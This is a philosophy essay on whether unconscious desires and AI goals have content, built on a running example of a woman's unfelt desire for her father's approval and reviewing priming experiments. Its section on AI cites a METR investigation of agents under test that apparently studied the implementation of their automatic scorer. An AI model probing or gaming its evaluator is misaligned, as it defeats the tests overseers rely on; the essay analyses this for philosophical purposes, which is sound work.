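In a reply to Searle, *Consciousness and the varieties of aboutness* (1994), Martin Davies argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive scientists also appeal to kinds that don't depend on consciousness. On this proposal, the state that guides Anna's hand can be about a cup in one way, and her conscious wish for coffee can be about coffee in another. Her desire for approval is harder to classify because it is as unfelt as the state that guides her hand, but it interacts with her beliefs about bridges, jobs and her father, as her conscious wishes do.

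Angela Mendelovici draws a similar distinction in her reply to Piccinini's post criticising her 2023 paper with Bourget. She separates a "hard" problem of aboutness from several "easy" ones. The hard problem is to explain the aboutness we notice in ourselves when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. The easy problems include explaining the kind of representation that neuroscientists talk about. She grants that researchers have done a great deal of work on such representation, and that it might turn out to be the same thing as the aboutness we notice, but she says that someone would have to argue for this.

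Mendelovici also counts the aboutness involved in everyday explanations of behaviour among the easy problems. The sister's remark about Anna is one such explanation. So even if Mendelovici is right about the hard problem, a theory of function, reward or prediction might explain what the sister is talking about.

### Mattering to someone, and seeing red

According to Mendelovici and Bourget, any theory of intentionality must appeal to something that is enough to make a state about something, and it must make correct predictions about particular cases.

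Piccinini sees no real difficulty in the first requirement, since whatever explains intentionality is sufficient for it. Mendelovici agrees, but replies that one must first show that the theory does explain it. Her reply reflects the familiar worry that a causal link to a thing doesn't explain why a state is about that thing from the person's point of view. The worry is stronger for desire. A state in Anna's brain may have the function of winning approval, but that function alone doesn't make approval matter to her, just as the function of her heart valves doesn't make her blood flow matter to her.

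The state in Anna's brain, unlike a valve, interacts with her beliefs, and it has led her to turn down two better-paid jobs. Her father's approval matters to her in the sense that she arranges her life around it. It doesn't matter to her in the sense that she can bring it to mind as something she wants, but on any theory, a disavowed desire lacks that feature. The objection is therefore much stronger against a tracking account of conscious wishes than against a tracking account of Anna's unconscious one.

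The second requirement leads to an objection about colour, which the Encyclopedia attributes to Pautz and Mendelovici. When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her visual system tracks, roughly, the tendency of its surface to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. A tracking theorist should therefore say that her experience represents this tendency. But she seems to see a simple quality spread over the tomato, with no obvious connection to wavelengths. A tracking theorist might answer that her experience represents the tendency without revealing what it is, just as she can see water without seeing that it is H₂O.

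Papineau, in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, offers another way to avoid the problem. He holds that sensory experiences contain "quasi-objects" and "quasi-properties" that have no constitutive connection with the world beyond. If the red that seems to cover the tomato is only a feature of the experience, the experience doesn't represent that red, and a tracking theorist can't be wrong about what it represents. But Papineau then has to give up the natural idea that seeing is by nature about the world. The dispute has little bearing on Anna, since her desire doesn't involve colour. It would affect her case only if every contentful state had to get its content in the same way.

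### Objections to phenomenal intentionality itself

Some critics go further and deny that the felt feature Mendelovici has in mind is aboutness at all. In *Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality*, Voltolini (2019) argues that if Madonna imagines one man and Lady Gaga sees another, we can infer that their mental states share a property, that of being *of* something. But imagining and seeing feel quite different, so if aboutness came from how a state feels, there would be as many kinds of aboutness as there are kinds of experience. Kriegel answers that these kinds could belong to one family, as raspberries and strawberries are both berries. Voltolini insists that the two states have the same property, not merely related ones.

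Perhaps the common property is a feeling of being directed at something. Voltolini doubts that this feeling is enough for aboutness, because people can seem to see flashes in the dark when their experience isn't of anything. He is certain that it isn't necessary, because people have desires that they aren't thinking about and that involve no such feeling. In his example, Oedipus "craves for what he has longed for all along, namely Jocasta". The craving is conscious and the longing was not, but both are for Jocasta. They also have the same aspectual shape, since in both Oedipus wants her as Jocasta and not as his mother.

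The usual reply is that the unconscious longing has derived content. Voltolini compares a king, who governs in his own right, with a viceroy, who governs in the king's name. Both have the same power, and he thinks original and derived content are likewise the same property. If the sentence about Oedipus is literally true, this is a serious objection to Pitt and Mendelovici, who identify aboutness with something felt. It does less damage to those who claim only that all aboutness *depends* on felt states, since a viceroy's power, though real, depends on there being a king.

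Ordinary sentences are also uncertain evidence. We call both a child and a breakfast healthy, though the word doesn't name one property that they share. And if Anna came to feel a wish for approval after a month of talks with her sister, she would say that she had wanted it all along, but she would say the same about reassurance if she came to feel a wish for that after a month with the therapist.

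Sacchi (2021), in *Is so-called Phenomenal Intentionality Real Intentionality?*, accepts that conscious states have a felt "ofness" that we can notice by looking inward. She denies that this ofness is intentionality, which has two defining marks. First, a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, as when the astronomer Le Verrier thought about Vulcan, a planet that was never there. Second, a thought has an aspectual shape, so two thoughts can present the same object in different ways.

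Sacchi tests felt ofness for these marks by asking what a woman is aware of when she sees a lemon, and when she has a hallucination exactly like it. The experiences feel the same, so she should be aware of the same sort of thing both times, and it can't be a real lemon. It also doesn't seem to be anything abstract, since it looks like a solid object in front of her. The best remaining candidate is an appearance, which exists only while it appears and is exactly as it appears. But an appearance can't fail to exist while she is aware of it, and it can't appear in two different ways without being two appearances, so felt ofness has neither mark.

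Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that it isn't a relation to any object. For Kriegel, thinking of a lemon is thinking in a certain way, "lemon-wise". Sacchi argues that this version fails too, and asks how a feature entirely internal to the mind could be directed at anything. As she describes Kriegel's view, a thought connects us with the world by being true or accurate, which is a property it has in addition to its intentionality.

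Sacchi treats aboutness as directedness at an object, and she acknowledges that an opponent might instead start from content that can be accurate or inaccurate. For desires, the equivalent is to start from satisfaction conditions. Anna's conscious hope that her father will ring is satisfied if he rings, and we can say this without deciding whether the hope is directed at an inner object.

Neither critic gives tracking theorists much support. Voltolini thinks their programme is also deeply flawed, and Sacchi believes the felt feature is relevant to intentionality, though not identical to it. But if they are right, the lack of felt directedness in Anna's desire is no reason to deny that it is about her father.

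### Facts and definitions

Pitt and a teleological theorist could agree about every episode in Anna's childhood and everything that happens in her brain, but some of their disagreements would still be factual. They disagree about whether thinking has an experience of its own, which is a question about what experience is like, even if introspection hasn't settled it. They might also disagree about whether consciousness is a kind of tracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it is, a tracking theory and the phenomenal intentionality theory could both be true. To learn why Anna kept drawing as a girl, they would have to find out about her past.

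If Anna's state has the function of winning her father's approval, a teleological theorist will say that she got what she wanted when he praised her to his friend. Pitt will say that she did not. Both know what her father said and how she behaved afterwards, and no further discovery about Anna would bring them to agree, because they differ over what counts as content.

Mendelovici wouldn't accept that this makes the dispute merely verbal. In her view, we fix what the word "intentionality" refers to by pointing to clear examples in our own conscious lives, and then we have to discover what intentionality is. Voltolini denies that we can do this. If someone at a party points out "the man drinking a Martini" and the man is really drinking water, we still know who they mean because we can see him. But Voltolini says that philosophers posit intentionality as part of a theory, so once they give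 up the theory's description of it, they have nothing left to point to.

If the examples of aboutness include only conscious thoughts and experiences, Anna's desire counts as being about her father only if it resembles them in the right way. If the examples also include the desires people ordinarily attribute to one another, her desire is already one of the things a theory of aboutness has to explain.

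## Whether borrowed content can explain behaviour

Anna's sister explains the telephone calls and the refused jobs by Anna's desire for their father's approval. She assumes that the desire has these effects because it is a desire for his approval and not, say, a desire to live in Spain. But if the desire has its content only because of a conscious wish that Anna never has, or a verdict that nobody ever gives, it is hard to see how that content could have anything to do with her picking up the telephone.

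The objection has four steps:

1. Anna's unconscious desire causes her telephone calls, and it does so because it is a desire for her father's approval.
2. What a state causes depends only on what the state is like in itself at the time.
3. If the desire's content is borrowed, that content is not part of what the desire is like in itself. It consists in a relation to something else, such as a conscious wish the desire could produce, feelings elsewhere in Anna's mind, or an ideal interpreter's verdict.
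4. So if the desire's content is borrowed, the desire does not cause the calls because it is a desire for her father's approval.

The conclusion contradicts step 1, so anyone who believes in borrowed content must reject step 2 or accept a weaker version of what the sister says.

Pitt describes a conflict between four principles that all seem true: beliefs and desires cause behaviour, they do so because of their contents, states have their causal powers because of their intrinsic properties, and contents are not intrinsic. He raises the problem for tracking theorists such as Fodor and Dretske, so it isn't limited to philosophers who start from consciousness. If lightning assembled a copy of Anna, the copy would telephone her father just as she does, even though its states would have no content on a teleological theory. Anna's history then seems to make no difference to what her brain does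 on a particular evening.

A vending machine shows why step 2 is tempting. It responds to a ten-pound note's size, ink and metal strip, so it would accept a good enough forgery too. The note's being worth ten pounds therefore has no effect on the machine.

### Searle and the cause that is not yet there

Prata presses the objection against Searle. Searle holds that an unconscious state is only a capacity to cause conscious ones, but also that it can affect what people do while it remains unconscious. Prata argues that these claims are incompatible. We believe in unconscious states because they explain things, and they can explain things only if they have effects. They can have effects as mental states only if they have their mental properties at that time. An unfelt pain would need the quality of pain, and an unconscious intention would need its content. So unconscious states must have these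 properties while the person is not conscious of them, which Searle denies.

Searle's comparison with poison doesn't help him here. Poison in a closed bottle isn't harming anyone, and it counts as poison because it could. But Anna's desire is already having an effect when she refuses a job. Prata limits his conclusion to cases like hers. He allows that an unconscious state with no current effects, such as a sleeper's belief about a capital city, may be only a capacity.

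In a companion paper, *O problema da forma aspectual na concepção de Searle sobre o inconsciente*, Prata finds an ambiguity like the one Ludwig found. Searle sometimes says only that no description of neurons can fully capture an aspectual shape, and sometimes that neurons have none. If he means only that descriptions fall short, Anna's neurons might already be directed at her father's approval, and this could help cause her calls. But then her desire would have its aspect without help from consciousness. If he means that neurons have no aspectual shape, he keeps his connection principle but can't say that the unfelt desire acts because of its aspect.

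Prata concludes that some aspectual shapes exist in the brain independently of consciousness. He thinks Searle overlooks this by inferring too much from the fact that we know our own mental states by being conscious of them. But his argument depends on the claim that a state can explain behaviour as a mental state only if its mental properties are present and at work. The replies to the general objection mostly challenge this claim.

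### Letting the brain state do the work

The simplest reply is that one of Anna's brain states causes the calls, and we use the phrase "desire for her father's approval" to identify that state. On Searle's account, the same state could also make her consciously wish for his approval, so we can identify it by that wish.

This is consistent, but it gives up half of step 1. A glass of red wine can stain a tablecloth and make Anna drowsy. The stain might help us tell which glass she drank from, but it doesn't explain her drowsiness, because the wine's power to stain is separate from its power to make her drowsy. If the brain state's power to produce a conscious wish is just as separate from its power to produce telephone calls, the sister's mention of approval identifies the right state but doesn't explain the calls.

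The two powers don't seem that separate. If Anna consciously wanted her father's approval, we would expect her to call him when a client accepted a design, and the unfelt state makes her do that. A defender of borrowed content needs to explain why the same state has both powers.

Pitt doesn't believe in borrowed content, but his account of causation offers a way for it to explain behaviour. He adapts Dretske's idea of *structuring causes*, which explain why one thing is set up to cause another. In Dretske's example, a strip made of two metals bends as a room cools and switches on a furnace. The strip would close the switch even if the bending had nothing to do with temperature. But someone connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates explains why its bending turns on the heat.

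In Pitt's account, conscious thought trains the brain and so plays the engineer's part. Encodings cause one another because of their physical properties, but they are connected as they are because of what the earlier thoughts were about. If Anna's girlhood wish for approval left an encoding that still makes her post drawings, her calls and parcels happen partly because of that wish, which she had more than thirty years ago.

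A defender of derived content can use the same history. Perhaps the early wish gave the brain state both its effects and its content, which would explain why the two match. This fits Strawson's (2010) proposal that past conscious thinking gives unconscious states their content. It doesn't help accounts on which the content comes from an interpreter or from a wish Anna might have in future, because neither shaped her brain.

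Pitt's solution has two limits. It covers only desires that grew out of conscious ones, so if Anna had never consciously wanted her father's approval, her present state would need a different explanation. It also assumes that a conscious wish can change the brain because of what it is a wish for. Pitt says he has no account of how this happens and treats it as part of the unsolved mind-body problem.

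### Explaining by a pattern

Another reply rejects step 2, or at least denies that it applies to every good explanation. Suppose a man is late for work because of the rush hour. The van in front stopped his car, and the bus in front of that stopped the van. The rush hour itself made no physical contact with his car, yet it explains his lateness better than the van does, since he would also have been late behind any other vehicle or on the next road.

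In the same way, a neuroscientist might trace the signals that moved Anna's hand to the telephone last Tuesday. Unlike the sister's explanation, the trace wouldn't show that Anna would have sent a letter if the line had been dead, or that she wouldn't have called if her father had just told her he despised the design.

Network theorists and interpretivists can both give this reply, but it causes difficulty for Kriegel. His interpreter ascribes the desire because it makes sense of the telephone calls. If Anna has the desire because of the calls, how can she make the calls because of the desire? Part of the answer is that the interpreter relies on everything Anna does and feels over many years, while her sister may be explaining a single call. Similarly, the rush hour explains why the man was late, even though his car was one of the thousands that made it up. On this view, the desire cannot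 explain why Anna's life shows the pattern at all, though her sister may think it does.

Another difficulty is that the pattern explains the behaviour whether or not anyone interprets it. The man would be just as late if no traffic reporter called the traffic rush hour. If Anna's feelings and conduct explain last Tuesday's call, adding that an ideal interpreter would describe them as a desire for approval makes the call no easier to understand. This matters a good deal to Kriegel, who thinks that the interpreter's conscious thought gives the desire its content, but less to someone who follows Lewis in treating the interpreter as dispensable.

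A network theorist is in a better position, because some of the conscious states in her account have their own effects. Anna's relief after one call probably makes another call more likely. So the feelings that help give Anna's desire its content also help keep her telephoning, although on any given evening she has not yet felt the relief that the call will bring.

### The same problem for conscious wishes

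Defenders of borrowed content may also reply that nobody knows how the content of a *conscious* desire causes anything. Anna feels a wish for coffee and walks to the kitchen. Signals from her brain move her legs, and those signals have physical causes. If these causes are enough, it is unclear what the felt wish, with its content, contributes. Pitt admits that his view has this problem. The view avoids the clash between the four principles because it treats the content of a conscious thought as intrinsic to the thought. But he says that if what a thought is like isn't physical, we can't understand how it could give the thought any causal power.

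The comparison is partly fair, but the two cases differ. Anna's wish for coffee occurs in her just before she gets up, so a philosopher who thinks that experiences are brain processes can say that the feeling of wanting coffee is itself one of the causes of her walk. No one can say this about a wish for approval that never occurs, or about an interpreter who doesn't exist. Searle and Kriegel therefore have an extra problem about unconscious desires, even if nobody has solved the one about conscious desires.

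### Masked faces and thirsty people

Step 1 also makes the empirical assumption that states people don't feel can move them towards particular ends. Psychologists have looked for such states in the laboratory. Their experiments can show whether unfelt states influence what people pursue, and how sophisticated those states seem to be. They can't test step 2, because that would mean changing what a state is for while keeping the brain exactly as it was.

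In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) asked thirty-nine students how thirsty they were, then had them sort faces on a screen into men and women. Each face they sorted had a neutral expression and appeared just after another face, which was happy, neutral or angry and was shown for 16 milliseconds. The second face *masked* the first, meaning that it followed so quickly that people normally noticed only the second. After eight of these trials, the students could pour and drink as much as they liked from a jug of lemon-lime drink, while a hidden scale measured the amounts.

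The researchers estimated that thirsty students poured 37 millilitres and drank 12 after angry faces, poured 58 and drank 29 after neutral ones, and poured 79 and drank 46 after happy ones. Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable difference. The faces didn't change either group's mood ratings, even those made immediately afterwards.

In a second experiment, twenty-nine students took a single sip. Thirsty students who rated the drink immediately would have paid 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. They also wanted more after happy faces but didn't rate the drink more delicious, so the faces seemed to affect wanting without affecting enjoyment. The researchers measured mood with a twenty-word questionnaire and again found no change that they regarded as reliable.

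These effects were large, but the groups were small and the effects disappeared quickly. A further set of faces with the opposite expression had no significant effect on the first group, and in the second experiment, filling in the mood questionnaire first removed the difference in price.

Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, tried again with fifty students, showing the faces for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. Students shown the faces for 10 milliseconds drank about 34 grams after happy faces and 27 after angry ones. Those shown them for 200 milliseconds, long enough to see them plainly, drank about 41 and 32. The effect of expression on drinking was only just statistically significant. Thirst again strengthened the effect on drinking, but not on the amount poured. In a second experiment, forty-eight students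 were shown clearly visible pictures of other things, such as a dog or a gun. Pleasant pictures increased drinking, but thirst made no difference. This is modest support from one of the original researchers, and a much larger study by an independent team would provide better evidence.

It is also uncertain how well the masking worked. Winkielman and colleagues showed each student sixteen more flashes and asked which of two faces had appeared. The students were right 51.6 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second, neither significantly different from guessing. But sixteen trials are too few to show that a particular person saw nothing. In *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a post on the Replication Index blog that criticises this kind of research, a psychologist reports trying to mask smiling faces on a computer and being unable to stop people from detecting them.

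Another doubt is whether the feelings are unconscious. According to *Affective realism*, an entry on the website for psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, "unconscious affect" is a misnomer, because the drinkers feel the effect of the faces and merely don't know where the feeling comes from or what it influences. The drinkers' mood ratings didn't change, which is some evidence against this, but Winkielman and Gogolushko say that more sensitive measures might reveal a change and that their failure to find one supports only a tentative conclusion.

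Even if the result is sound and the reaction really is unfelt, the reaction needn't have much content to explain it. The drinkers knew that they were thirsty, and they could see the jug. The faces need only have strengthened or weakened an existing conscious desire, without changing what it was a desire for. Nothing in the results suggests that the unfelt reaction presented the drink in one way rather than another. The result fits theories that identify desire with a response to reward, but it would also fit any theory that lets an unfelt state strengthen a felt one.

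### Masked coins and the strength of a grip

For *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), Pessiglione and colleagues scanned the brains of eighteen people while they squeezed a handgrip for money. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound or a penny appeared between two masking images for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The harder people squeezed, the higher the fluid rose in an on-screen thermometer and the more of the coin's value they kept.

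People squeezed harder for a pound than for a penny whether the coin was shown for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, although at 17 and 50 they reported seeing almost none of the coins. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, a pound also produced more activity than a penny in the *ventral pallidum*, a region deep in the brain associated with reward, and a bigger change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Neither difference was significant at 17 milliseconds, so it is unclear what made people squeeze harder at that duration.

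To check what people could see, the researchers showed them the coins again and asked which one had appeared, telling them to guess if necessary. In the conditions where a person guessed no better than chance, the researchers still found a stronger grip and more activity in the pallidum for pounds. But selecting low scores doesn't exclude everyone who saw something, because someone who can see the coins slightly will sometimes score no better than chance by bad luck, especially in a short test. The same worry affects other fields, and *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (2025), a review of experiments on masked language, analyses how reliable such visibility tests are.

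Other researchers have since found similar effects, though usually small ones. In *Effort responses to suboptimal reward cues are related to striatal dopaminergic functioning* (2014), people pressed a key twenty-five times for one or ten cents. They took about 3.8 seconds for one cent and 3.1 for ten when they could see the coin, but 3.22 and 3.20 seconds when it was masked. *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements* (2021) reports that people made more rapid eye movements for larger masked rewards, although visible rewards had the strongest effect. The study strictly controlled for awareness and included a further experiment to check the result. *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory* (2024) pooled fifty-one studies with 1,767 participants and lists masked rewards among those that improved performance. The coin effect therefore has better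 support than the drinking effect, at least as a slight increase in effort.

To explain why people try harder for a more valuable coin, we need a state that rises with the coin's value and increases effort. It doesn't have to be about money rather than metal discs, or about winning rather than being paid. The pallidum responded to both visible and masked coins, which suggests a single process that people can only sometimes report. Searle could welcome this, since the masked state would probably have become conscious if the coin had stayed on the screen a little longer. A reward theorist could welcome it too, because the state affects effort whether or not it is conscious. Block would ask how we know that there was nothing it was like to be in the masked state, since the volunteers' reports show only that they couldn't say which coin they had seen.

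We learn little from any of this about desires like Anna's. Scitizen's *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, a summary by the researchers for general readers, points out that Freud's unconscious is supposed to motivate things that the conscious self doesn't want, and concludes that the experiment doesn't support his theory. The volunteers were willing to admit that they preferred a pound to a penny. They just didn't know which coin was at stake, whereas Anna knows whom she is telephoning and denies the wish.

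### Goals that people did not know they had

In the most ambitious experiments, researchers try to give people a goal without their knowledge. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that people who had seen words such as "strive" and "attain" in a puzzle did better on a demanding word task than people who had seen neutral words. In other experiments, people who had seen the achievement words were more likely to carry on after a signal to stop, and to go back to a task after an interruption. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, which guided people without their awareness. People could see the words plainly but supposedly didn't know that the words had affected them, so masking isn't an issue here.

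If these results held up, they would matter more to the argument than the faces or the coins. Persisting and returning to an unfinished task are the sort of behaviour that distinguishes wanting to achieve something from reacting to a picture. We would also expect them of Anna, who volunteers for a harder project whenever her father changes the subject.

Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the performance experiment in 2013 with ninety-eight people and found no effect of the achievement words. They again found none with sixty-six people, after adding a delay that Bargh's group had said made the effect stronger. Other famous results of this kind have also been hard to repeat. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), which discusses Bargh's earlier claim that words associated with old age make people walk more slowly, says that independent preregistered studies have largely failed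 to reproduce past priming effects and that most priming theorists have given up this research.

Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, reached a more favourable view. They combined many experiments on how priming affects behaviour and reported a moderate average effect, arguing that a large pool of studies avoids the limitations of any one procedure. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) replies that if researchers run many small studies and publish mainly the successful ones, the published record exaggerates the effect. Averaging exaggerated results does not remove the exaggeration, so preregistered replications deserve more weight than the average.

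Narrower claims may still hold. Takarada and Nozaki (2018), in *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion*, showed one group words about effort, each followed by a plainly visible positive word, and another group random letters in place of the effort words. They report that the first group gripped faster and harder, whether the effort words were barely visible or easy to read. But the experimenters had already asked everyone to grip at a signal, so the words, like the coins, may have added vigour to something people were consciously trying to do.

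An experiment closer to Anna's case would change what people believe. Suppose Pessiglione's volunteers were told halfway through that a penny on the screen would now earn them a pound and a pound would earn them a penny. If masked pennies immediately made them squeeze harder, the state produced by the unseen coin would be combining with their new belief, as Anna's desire combines with her belief about her father's taste in bridges. If masked pounds continued to have the greater effect for dozens of rounds, a trained response to the picture of a pound would be enough to explain it. In the actual experiment, a pound on the screen always stood for a pound, so the results fit either explanation. Even an immediate reversal would not show where the state got its content, because network and teleological theorists would both expect it.

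## What the theory implies for AI systems that are not conscious

Anna is conscious, although her desire is not. Her relief, her thoughts about her father and any wish she might come to feel belong to the same mind as the desire, so most philosophers who trace content to consciousness can look within her for the source of the desire's content. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that was never conscious would contain no such source. People still describe these systems as wanting things, sometimes with detailed evidence.

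Suppose, then, that today's AI systems are not conscious and can't become conscious while they run. Not everyone accepts this, and Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, observes that claims about conscious AI increasingly shape science, ethics and public debate, though he thinks that convincing first-person language is not enough to establish them. If the supposition is right, the phenomenal intentionality theory leads to a conclusion about the goals of AI systems:

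1. Only conscious states have original content.
2. The system has no conscious states.
3. So none of its states has original content.
4. The content of a goal is original, derived or merely as-if.
5. So the content of any goal the system has is derived or merely as-if.

Someone who accepts this can say that the system has at most *ascribed goals*, which are goals that an observer attributes to it. The observer may be right about the system if the goal has derived content, but has merely found a convenient way of talking if the content is only as-if. Either way, the system may be just as effective, as Anna's thermostat heats the room whether or not it has a desire to.

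The argument relies on the claim that only conscious states have original content, which the moderate version of the theory makes but the weak version does not. The determinacy argument bears most directly on machines. If no physical fact could make a girl mean plus rather than quus, no physical fact about a computer could give it a goal with equally exact content. But someone who thinks physical facts can settle a coarser question, such as whether Anna wants approval or reassurance, could ask why they couldn't settle a similar question about a machine.

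### A motive that METR ascribed to AI agents

METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, gives a real example in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined a July 2026 incident involving AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, with tools that let it carry out commands. An automatic scorer decided whether each agent passed the test. METR concluded that the incident "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answer keys.

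The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Information about the scorer would have helped with that, unlike another copy of the answers. METR also cautions that the data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that there was so much to read that the investigators delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

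Much like Anna's sister, METR had to choose between two motives that would lead to some of the same conduct, and it chose the one that better explained the whole record. But the agents' words fit the motive METR chose, while Anna's words contradict hers.

Suppose METR chose correctly. The versions of the theory still disagree about whether the agents had a motive with any content:

| View | The agents' motive | Anna's desire for approval |
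|---|---|---|
| Dispositional (Searle) | As-if, because nothing in the agents could cause a conscious wish | Real, if her brain could cause the conscious wish |
| Network (Loar, Horgan and Tienson) | No conscious states to link to, unless the minds of users or trainers count | Real, through its links to her feelings and thoughts |
| Interpretivist (Kriegel) | Possibly real, with derived content | Real, with derived content |
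| Eliminativist (Pitt) | No content | No content |

The table leaves out the view that unconscious states have an experience of their own, because it would make the agents conscious after all.

### Why the views disagree

On Searle's view, the agents lack desires only if they are unable to become conscious, since Anna still has desires when she is unconscious in dreamless sleep. Suppose engineers later build a conscious system with exactly the same internal pattern as the agents, and there the pattern causes a conscious wish to understand a scorer. By the reasoning Searle applied to people whose brains keep them from feeling thirst, today's agents would also have that desire but be prevented from feeling it. Searle could reply that the people in his example are conscious and merely miss one feeling, while the agents have no consciousness at all, so nothing is being blocked from it. That distinction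 is reasonable, but it makes the content of the pattern depend on what the rest of the system is like.

Searle can accept that the *sentences* in the transcripts are about the scorer, since words have derived content. He would deny only that the state which produced them was a wish about the scorer. He would also expect a mechanistic explanation to replace the one that cites a motive, as the discovery of auxin replaced the idea that plants turn their leaves to survive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced such agents' behaviour. Investigators could do this whichever view is right, because as-if motives also have causes.

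A network theorist has to decide whether the conscious states that give an unconscious state its content must be in the same mind. The child in Bourget's example borrows part of her thought about a barrister from adults, so content can sometimes pass from one person to another. But she adds what she borrows to thoughts and feelings of her own, such as her sense that someone was unkind to her father, whereas the agents would have to borrow all their content.

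The agents' goals could get their content from their trainers, in the way that a thermostat's dial is about twenty degrees because someone set it there. But then the goals should be the ones the trainers wanted the agents to have. METR's conclusion is interesting because presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to spend their time studying the scorer, and a goal that nobody intended can't get its content from an intention.

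However, a public convention can make derived content differ from what anyone intended. If Anna wants pears but leaves out a letter and writes "peas" on her shopping list, the list means peas, although nobody wanted any. Similarly, the agents' generated words are about a scorer because of how people use the word "scorer", whatever the trainers had in mind. The network theorist could say that the motive gets its content from these words. This works for the agents, but it is a poor general rule. An agent that behaved identically without generating a word about its aims would have no motive with content. And if a person's words settled what she wanted, Anna's denial would be true.

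On Kriegel's view, the ideal interpreter would have the information METR lacked. She would know about all of the agents' activity, the state of every part of each model, and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. For example, she would know whether they would have kept studying the scorer if they had learned that it would pass any answer. If they would have stopped, she would conclude that they wanted to understand it only in order to pass. If one such description of their goal made the best sense of the agents, they would have that goal for the same reason that Anna wants her father's approval. The table's entry is "possibly" because an interpreter who ascribed goals only to beings with experiences would ascribe none to the agents, though Kriegel's definition doesn't require that restriction.

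Pitt would say that neither the agents nor Anna's unfelt state has any content, but he could still find some point in METR's choice of words. On his account, Anna's state may at least encode a conscious wish she had as a girl. The agents never had a conscious wish, but the people who wrote their training text did. Khadangi describes how people write about their experiences, a model trained on that writing generates text in the first person, and a reader interprets the text by drawing on her own experiences. So on Pitt's view, when an investigator reads a transcript and thinks about a scorer, only the investigator has a thought with content.

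### "Merely ascribed"

If Kriegel is right, an engineer can't dismiss METR's conclusion on the grounds that METR merely ascribed a motive to a machine. Anna's desire for approval also has its content because an ideal interpreter would ascribe it to her. METR's investigators are not ideal interpreters, and neither is Anna's sister, but they can still be right if an ideal interpreter would agree with them.

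Anna would still differ from the agents, because she has many conscious wishes with original content alongside her unconscious desire, while the content of all the agents' goals would be derived. But this is a difference between Anna and the agents as a whole, and it doesn't make her unconscious desire more real than their motive.

Eliminativism can't support the claim that unconscious human desires are real and machine goals are not, because it denies content to both. The dispositional and network views do distinguish the two, provided that links to other people's minds don't count. So does Pautz's version of interpretation, on which a person's desires have to fit the reasons her experiences give her. The agents would have no experiences and so no reasons of this kind. But all three views have trouble explaining which desire Anna has, and anyone who relies on them to draw the contrast takes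 on that problem.

It is also unclear what is supposed to have the agents' motive. METR attributes the motive to an incident involving hundreds of agents, not to any one agent. Khadangi asks a similar question about the sentence "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down", where "the AI" might refer to a trained model, one of many copies running at once, or a service that combines models with memory and other software.

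The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Ludwig that turns this into a reason for tying mental states to consciousness. He holds that nothing determines whose state a nonconscious state is unless it is a disposition to produce a conscious state of the right sort. Anna's desire is hers because she would feel it if it became conscious. Nobody would ever feel the agents' motive. A critic can answer that we often settle ownership without appealing to feeling. A man's high blood pressure is his because it is in his body and affects his heart, even if he never notices it. Similarly, a goal might belong to whichever agent's actions it controls. This seems adequate for a single agent but helps less with a goal that hundreds of agents share. However, it can be just as hard to say whose aim it is when a committee of conscious people wants something that none of its members wants.

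### Machines that exist and machines that could exist

The claim that only conscious states have original content is about actual states. Even if it is true, it doesn't follow that a nonconscious machine *could not* have goals of another kind. In 1900, only humans could play chess, but that was no reason to think a chess-playing machine was impossible.

The theory applies to existing AI systems and to any that people build later, since those will be actual too. But its defenders can't use it to predict that no such system will be an exception. If someone built a machine whose states had content without depending on consciousness, the theory would be false. To rule this out, defenders would have to appeal to whatever convinced them of the theory.

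Some defenders' reasons would also apply to machines that could exist but don't. Pitt, for example, identifies the content of a thought with what it is like to think it. If content is a kind of experience, as water is H₂O, then nothing could have content without experience. Other defenders say only that experience *grounds* content, so that a state has its content because of what it is like. This leaves open whether an unconscious machine's states could have content for some other reason, as one room may be warm because of a stove and another because of the sun. The determinacy argument would rule out content in any machine whose states were purely physical, which is the only kind anyone is trying to build.

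Kriegel puts the theory in stronger terms. In his picture, content enters the world with consciousness and is then "passed around" to things that aren't conscious, such as words, paintings and traffic signs. He says it appears to follow that without phenomenal intentionality there would be no intentionality at all. This fits badly with his ideal interpreter, who could find a desire in a zombie Anna. She could presumably also find goals in copies of the agents that came together by chance in a universe where nothing was ever conscious, but on the stronger claim those goals would have no content. Kriegel could insist that her verdicts count only if there is some actual consciousness. Then whether a machine had goals would depend on whether anything, anywhere, had ever felt something, even if it had never had any contact with the machine.

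Under the theory, machines could also have original content if consciousness consisted in a state's role among other states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia allows. A computer with states in the right roles would then be conscious, so it would not be one of the systems this section discusses. Someone who is sure that no computer program could be conscious has already rejected this possibility, but the phenomenal intentionality theory gives no reason to reject it.

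### Representation without desire

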